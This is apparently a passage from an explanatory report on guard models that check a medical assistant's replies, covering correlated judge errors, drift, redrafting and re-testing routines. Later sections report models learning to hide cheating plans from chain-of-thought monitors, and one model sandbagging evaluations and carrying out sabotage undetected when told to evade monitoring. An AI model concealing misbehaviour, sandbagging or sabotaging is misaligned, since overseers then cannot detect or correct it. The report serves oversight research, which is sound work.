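Across all the judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's received higher marks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This correlation does not prove that similarity causes the favouritism. Still, a health service that replaces an assistant's self-review with a judge from another company may keep part of the bias it wanted to remove.

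Adding more models does not reliably help. If 15 models made independent errors and each answered 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

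At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A person taking a law exam can't use this without knowing which model was right, but a governor could refer a reply to a nurse whenever any model flags it. The problem is false alarms. If 15 judges with independent errors each flagged 1% of acceptable replies, together they would flag about 14%, or 14,000 a day.

All of this evidence comes from exam questions, and guard models checking replies might share more errors or fewer. As described earlier, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. This suggests that a different kind of checker may add more than another general language model. For the medical assistant, that checker could be the ordinary program already suggested for comparing doses with the leaflet.

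### A governor weaker than the system it checks

Operators often use a small model to check a larger one because it is cheaper, but the small model may not know enough to do this well. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves and underestimated the accuracy of more accurate ones. A judge that relies on its own answers accepts errors it shares and rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

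Suppose a judge can answer the easiest 80% of questions correctly. One assistant can answer only the easiest 60%, and another can answer the easiest 90%. When the judge and an assistant are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the study. The judge then accepts the following shares of answers:

| | Truly correct | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker assistant | 60% | 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72% |
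| Stronger assistant | 90% | 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 86% |

The judge ranks the assistants correctly but measures less than half the gap between them. It also raises false alarms on a tenth of the stronger assistant's answers, all of them correct answers to questions that the judge gets wrong.

A weaker governor can still be useful when checking a reply is easier than writing it. For example, a small model given a medicine's leaflet can check a dose even if it can't work out why a child has a fever. A small model can also know things a larger one does not, so size is a poor guide to what a model knows. Goel and colleagues trained models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on particular tasks, where they were on average 4.1 percentage points more accurate than models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not been trained on those tasks. The larger models then improved by 7.4 points when they learned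 from the smaller ones' labels, and they gained most where the two had made different mistakes. These experiments studied training rather than monitoring.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan argues that a judge can measure drift even in a model more capable than itself, because a constant bias cancels out in a before-and-after comparison. Kaplan makes exceptions for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

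However, Fiedler's results showed that a judge's errors can depend on the model it is judging. If an update turned the weaker assistant in the table into the stronger one, accuracy would rise by 30 points but the judge would report a rise of only 14. Kaplan cites the null test as direct support, but that test compared a model with itself, so it can't show that the judge's errors stay the same when the model changes. The argument is more convincing for Kaplan's own questions, since a judge needs little expertise to recognise that a model has asked for more power. It also doesn't help with checking individual replies, because a governor that always misses doses given in spoonfuls would produce consistent drift readings but let all of those doses reach parents.

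### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which engineers can multiply probabilities after all. Their work grew out of a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so engineers could not plausibly claim that it had no faults, only that it would fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needed shutting down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

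For a system like this, Littlewood and Rushby multiply two different kinds of probability. One is $p_A$, the probability that the complex channel fails on a given occasion. The other is $p_B$, the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one occasion on which it would fail. The whole system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Assuming the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does,

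$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B$$

The multiplication is valid here because a hard occasion makes the complex channel more likely to fail but does not change whether the simple channel is free of faults.

The argument treats both probabilities as known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and a misunderstanding of what the system should do could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for causes of failure that the channels share. With cautious illustrative values, the bound is

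$$C + p_A\,p_B = 10^{-5} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

or one failure in 50,000 occasions. The shared causes account for half of this, so making either channel better could at most halve the bound.

A learned governor gets no benefit from this result. Suppose the medical assistant is the complex channel, which commits a breach in 0.1% of replies, and its governor is the simple one. Everyone knows that the governor sometimes errs, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The bound is then

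$$0.1\% \times 1 = 0.1\%$$

which is the breach rate without a governor. The governor still stops most breaches, but this argument cannot give it credit for doing so. The service has to measure how many of the assistant's own breaches it misses. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also restrict the bound to special cases in which one channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

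Even for a simple checker, a single failure in final testing invalidates the claim. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel, because a fault that escaped their earlier analysis undermines the evidence that no others remain. But a developer who finds a case that a guard model missed usually adds it to the training data and carries on.

Parts of a governor could meet this standard. The health service could write a short program that refuses to cancel a booking unless the patient in the conversation owns it. Suppose a learned governor misses 5% of wrongful cancellations and engineers put the chance of any fault in the program at 1%. The two together miss at most

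$$5\% \times 1\% = 0.05\%$$

plus an allowance for shared causes. The two learned checkers in the earlier example missed 2.5%. However, the 0.05% is an average over the engineers' uncertainty. If the program does contain a fault, it might fail on every wrongful cancellation that the learned governor misses, and the real rate would be 5%. The program also does nothing about doses or any other kind of breach.

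Even a perfect checker helps only if somebody or something acts on its alarm. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel control computer had generated the right pumping commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

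### What model checking proved about the consequence engine

A formal proof is among the strongest evidence that a checker is perfect. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used model checking to test properties of the consequence engine, the simulator that filters a robot's actions by their predicted harm. The original engine was a Python program that scored actions with weighted sums. They rewrote it in a small language designed for verification and replaced the sums with a strict order of priorities.

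The first model had a robot and two simulated people on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, while the robot could move to any square. The model checker examined every possible course of events and proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because a person could fall in when the hole lay between them and the robot. A related tool calculated that one person never fell in and the other had a 71.9% chance of doing so.

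Dennis, Fisher and Winfield could prove a narrower claim, that a person did not fall in whenever the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. This was partly luck, because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and from there it never had to choose between two people it could reach. They say that a different rule for choosing among safe moves would have changed the outcome.

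They then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions and let each have any combination of four predicted harms: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gave 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker covered them all. It proved that the engine selected an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do the same. Similar proofs for the other harms confirmed that the engine followed its intended priorities.

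This proof is about predictions, so if the simulator leaves out a second hole, the engine can send somebody towards it without violating the proven property. Each proof also covers only one choice at a time. When Winfield's physical robot switched back and forth between two people and saved neither, every separate choice could have satisfied the property. The engine cannot look ahead to a position where every remaining action is bad. People also have to decide beforehand which harms matter most.

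Dennis and Fisher describe a similar proof for ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for an unmanned aircraft. The proof shows that ETHAN selects a plan that violates an ethical principle only when every available alternative is worse. But it assumes that the planning software has correctly listed the principles each plan violates.

The health service could use the same method to prove that its governor blocks every reply marked as giving a child's dose without asking for a weight. But a learned model would still have to mark those replies. If it fails to mark one in 20 of them, the governor will let those through despite the proof.

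## How a governor's accuracy changes in use

A measured miss rate applies only to the governor, assistant, mix of requests and version of the rules that were tested. If the health service measures 5% in March and any of these has changed by September, the figure may be wrong. The service would probably not notice, because the governor keeps producing scores whether or not they are accurate.

### New kinds of request

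Suppose a new weight-loss injection becomes popular and patients start asking about it. The governor's training data contained few replies on the subject, and it misses 30% of the breaches among them. If these make up a fifth of all breaches, the overall miss rate is

$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$$

which is double the measured rate, although nobody has touched the governor or the assistant.

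*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), which describes an entry in a text-analysis competition, reports a much larger loss. The team trained a multilingual safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data similar to its training data but 0.448 on the competition's test set. The team took third place with a cruder system, which checked separately whether the request was harmful and whether the model had refused. It recognised refusals with more than 100 hand-written patterns in 22 languages. The cruder system probably held up better because people and models phrase refusals similarly whatever the subject.

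Not all ten guard models that Young tested lost as much accuracy as the best one, which fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. One of IBM's models lost only 6.5 points on the newly written prompts. However, the published ranges suggest that it got little more than half of the prompts right, whether they were newly written or not, so a small loss is not enough reason to choose a governor.

### An updated assistant

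A supplier's update can change how the assistant writes without changing what it recommends. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether this matters to four open safety judges. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model rewrite them in other styles. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels in at least 99% of cases. The counts below, calculated from the published rates, compare the original replies with versions written as stories:

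| Judge | Harmful replies missed (of 50) | Harmless replies flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6, then 18 | 11, then 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25, then 35 | 5, then 2 |
| WildGuard | 1, then 6 | 6, then 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2, then 1 | 6, then 9 |

Three of the judges became more lenient and Llama Guard became slightly stricter, so no single threshold adjustment would have corrected them all. Bullet points, by contrast, slightly improved every judge's accuracy. With only 50 replies of each kind, the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the tripling of HarmBench's misses probably isn't. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) argues that a guard model should handle ordinary variation in phrasing before anyone expects it to withstand deliberate attacks.

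If an update made the medical assistant chattier and raised its governor's miss rate from 5% to 15%, ten more breaches a day would reach patients. The governor would flag 1,084 replies a day instead of 1,094, a change too small for the drift charts to detect.

Even without a change of style, accuracy depends on which model wrote the reply. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of one model's replies to plainly harmful requests and 58% of another's, where guessing would have scored 50%. The test was harder than ordinary traffic because it included only replies that another automatic judge had marked as harmful, so many of the harmless replies were of a kind that misleads judges.

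Governors that read the assistant's internal numbers are more likely to be affected by an update than those that read text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier on a model's embeddings and then added noise to imitate an update. The classifier's detection score fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, the score for guessing. They describe the noise as rotating an embedding by about one degree, but by the paper's formula, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, which rotates an embedding of length 1 by about 30 degrees. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a large random disturbance, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

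Sahoo and colleagues found that when the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 51.7%, its average confidence had dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors were confident ones. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily have missed the failure. They recommend retraining such classifiers and testing them on labelled data at every model update.

### A revised standard

Changing a rule changes which replies count as breaches. Suppose the health service starts requiring every reply that recommends paracetamol to warn about cold remedies that also contain it. If 50 replies a day lack the warning and a guard model that predates the change detects none of them, the governor now misses 55 of 150 breaches, or 37%.

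A governor that reads the policy may still fail to adapt when somebody edits the text. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking items that violated a policy, removing only the violated rule, and checking whether each model now returned the verdict "safe". A general model with 4 billion parameters did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a specialised guard model twice the size, did so in only 36%. It seems to rely more on what it learned about typical violations than on the rules it is given. The general model's 64% may partly reflect a tendency to call most things safe, since it also did badly at finding violations under the full policy.

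After a service withdraws a rule, a governor like DynaGuard might keep applying it. For example, if the service lifts a ban on discussing a recalled medicine, the governor might still block correct answers about the medicine.

Training a guard model on written policies helps mainly with similar policies. In *UniGuard*, it raised one small model's score on a policy benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but the training and test policies came from the same field, and scores on two other benchmarks barely changed. Reasoning gives a small but more general benefit. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guard models that reason did 3% to 4% better on custom policies than those that do not. It suggests using the faster mode, without reasoning, while the standard stays the same and switching to reasoning when the standard changes.

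Image guards have the same weakness. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), models trained under a very strict or very permissive policy did significantly worse under other policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) offers a good test for this, in which a model gets the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts. The health service could test its governor the same way, using replies that are allowed under one version of its rule and forbidden under the other. A governor that gives such a reply the same verdict under both versions is not applying the rule change, even if its overall accuracy is high.

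### A change to the governor itself

Operators replace governors for ordinary reasons, such as a cheaper model or a supplier that withdraws the old one. A new model needs a new threshold, and smaller changes can also affect accuracy. Young gave five guard models the same test prompts inside seven different instruction templates. Depending on the model, accuracy varied across the templates by between 1.0 and 20.7 percentage points. Tidying the wording of a governor's prompt could therefore change its error rates as much as replacing the model would.

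A rented judge can also change even if the health service does nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because their suppliers often update or retire them without notice. The Writerslogic team used fixed versions of its models and removed the randomness from their answers. A service can do the same if its supplier offers fixed versions. If not, it needs to run the authenticity tests on its governor as well as on its assistant.

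### Redrafting until a reply passes

Many systems respond to a flag by having the assistant write another draft, and release the first one that passes. Most requests to the medical assistant almost never produce a breach, so redrafting makes little difference to them. But suppose a parent asks a difficult question about combining medicines, and 20% of the assistant's drafts are breaches. With $q$ for that share, $m$ for the miss rate and $f$ for the false positive rate, the share of released replies that are breaches is

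$$\frac{q\,m}{q\,m + (1-q)(1-f)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.010}{0.802} \approx 1.2\%$$

This is much better than 20%. If the service blocked flagged drafts instead of redrafting them, about 20% of such requests would get no answer and 1.0% would get a breach. With redrafting, every request gets an answer and 1.2% get a breach.

Any breach that was released had already passed the governor, so running the governor again on the released replies would catch few or none of them. An audit that used the same governor would therefore make it seem that redrafting had removed the problem.

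The benefit shrinks on harder requests:

| Drafts that are breaches | Average drafts per request | Released replies that are breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 6.9 | 31% |
| 100% | 20 | 100% |

If the assistant can't answer a question acceptably, unlimited redrafting only delays the breach. A limit of three drafts would let a breach through in about 14% of these cases and send the rest to a nurse. These figures assume the governor has an independent 5% chance of missing the breach in each draft. If the governor can't detect breaches on a whole subject, the first draft gets through and the limit makes no difference.

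*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same effect in reverse. Researchers who measure how often a model produces harmful text sometimes sample many replies and stop when a judge marks one as harmful, which collects the judge's false alarms. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies it had marked as harmful. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) In one comparison, the method that sampled most heavily appeared most effective, but it came last once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

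### When the assistant learns what passes

The calculation so far treats the governor's 5% miss rate as fixed, but training the assistant can raise it. A developer might reward the assistant for drafts that pass, or train the next version on released replies. Either method reinforces replies that follow the rules, but it also reinforces rule-breaking replies worded in ways the governor misses, because the governor passes both kinds.

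Suppose the assistant either learns to commit half as many breaches or learns phrasings that hide half of them:

| | Drafts that are breaches | Miss rate | Drafts flagged | Released replies that are breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| Better behaviour | 10% | 5% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| Better concealment | 20% | 50% | 10.8% | 11.2% |

The share of flagged drafts falls by almost half whether the assistant behaves better or conceals its breaches, but concealment leaves about 20 times as many breaches among the released replies. If the assistant learned to conceal every breach from the governor, about 20% of released replies would be breaches, the same as with no governor.

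This happened in a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They used one language model to read another's written reasoning, or chain of thought, during training and flag plans to cheat on its tasks. Monitoring worked well because the model often stated such plans openly. When the researchers also penalised the model for those statements, it learned to leave out its intentions and went on cheating, which left the monitor with less evidence of the misconduct.

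*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, called readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that developers could lose this opportunity by changing the training rewards or by adopting designs in which models reason in numbers instead of words. To preserve it, developers first have to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of tests for this, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) publicly released most of the test data.

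These measurements also go out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

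OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The improvement may well be real, and the evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade. But both kinds of learning in the table halved the flags. If the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, the comparison needs to be corrected for how much more misbehaviour the monitor now misses.

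OpenAI's policy is to keep models' written reasoning from the graders that assign rewards in training, so that models are not rewarded for hiding their plans. Such a policy has proved difficult to follow. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, though it found no clear loss of monitorability. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

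A health service that rents its assistant can't control any of this, but it can avoid repeating the problem on a smaller scale. If its engineers choose between two system prompts by counting flags, they may pick the one whose breaches are harder to detect. They should compare the prompts using a check that plays no part in writing or selecting replies, such as nurses' labels on a random sample.

### A routine for testing again

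The health service needs a frozen test set, a fixed collection of labelled replies that nobody uses for training. If the governor has no randomness, any difference in its verdicts on this set shows that the governor has changed. With 300 breaches in the set, a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% would mean about 30 misses instead of 15.

But a frozen test set contains last year's questions and the old assistant's style, so it can't show how accurate the governor is on new questions and styles. To measure that, the service needs fresh audit samples from current traffic. It should add newly discovered breaches to a separate part of the test set, so that scores on the original part stay comparable from year to year. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of its model for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured, and built new tests from those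 failures.

Before replacing a governor, the service can run the old and new ones side by side on the same traffic, with only the old one able to block. Suppose the old governor flags 1,094 replies in a day, the new one flags 1,000, and 850 replies are flagged by both. Nurses then need to read only the 394 replies on which the two disagree. If they find four breaches that only the old governor caught and seven that only the new one caught, the difference could easily be chance. If the same rates held for 20 days, the totals would be 80 and 140, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. The nurses should also look at what the 80 breaches missed by the new governor have in common, because a governor that catches more breaches overall may not be an improvement if it no longer recognises doses given in spoonfuls. This comparison does not reveal breaches that both governors miss.

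The service also has to decide in advance what will trigger a new test, because a team in a hurry can always find a reason to skip one. A reasonable set of triggers might be:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| New governor model, prompt or threshold | The frozen test set, then both governors side by side |
| New version of the assistant | The new version's answers to saved patient questions, labelled by nurses |
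| Edited rule | Replies that the old and new rules treat differently, after relabelling the frozen set |
| Alarm from a drift chart, or a new subject above 2% of requests | A fresh sample of replies on that subject |
| Serious breach that reached a patient | Similar replies that the governor passed |
| Three months without any of these | The frozen set and a fresh audit sample |

The last row is needed because automatic alarms miss some changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for changes in a classifier's scores. When the researchers switched the input to a different kind of text at a known moment, the monitor detected the change in all ten tests with one classifier and in seven of ten with another. But when they used text designed to fool the second classifier, its scores fell to about 0.01, the same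 as for safe text, so the monitor could not detect the change. The first classifier's scores on that text rose from 0.05 to 0.78. Watching a second governor's scores can help, though this result comes from only 22 examples.

### Who checks the checker

The routine depends on nurses, who also make mistakes. The service can test them by planting known breaches in their queue, but whoever chooses which replies to plant can also be wrong, so that choice seems to need its own check.

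Adding more language models as judges does not end this regress. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some kinds of request on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of its four judges judged 51% to 59% of replies correctly overall, but only 17% to 30% of the replies that the other three had all misjudged. A further judge would therefore have been most likely to fail on the replies that the existing judges all got wrong.

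The chain can end sooner when a fact settles the question. For example, a program short enough for engineers to examine completely can look up whether a patient has an appointment on Tuesday. For questions of judgement, such as whether a reply causes needless distress, the chain has to end with a person who has authority over the decision and is accountable for it.

The chain of checks need not be long, because each level has much less to check than the one below. The governor checks 100,000 replies a day, nurses might audit 200, and a senior pharmacist might review ten of the nurses' labels, with time to discuss each one with a colleague. The levels also fail in different ways. A tired nurse is unlikely to miss the same replies, for the same reasons, as a guard model with no training data on a new medicine.

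OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before each new stage of use, and that the company tests monitorability during training and again before deployment. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that other safety-critical industries use, as a goal. A committee that reads such documentation still relies on the staff who ran the tests and chose what to include.

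Outside reviewers can question the reasoning even when they can't repeat the work. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern that the accidental grading had raised about deploying the affected models. This second opinion is useful, but it relied on evidence from OpenAI's own investigation.

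The health service, too, has to take some things on trust. It assumes that the log contains every reply and that the audit sample is random, though an outside auditor could test both by drawing the sample directly from the servers. It also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is easier to believe if the audit uses ordinary traffic. Finally, it assumes that its rules are good. If asking for a child's weight delayed urgent treatment more often than it prevented a wrong dose, the governor, the nurses and the pharmacist could all apply the rule perfectly without revealing the problem, and somebody would have to check what happened to the children to find it.
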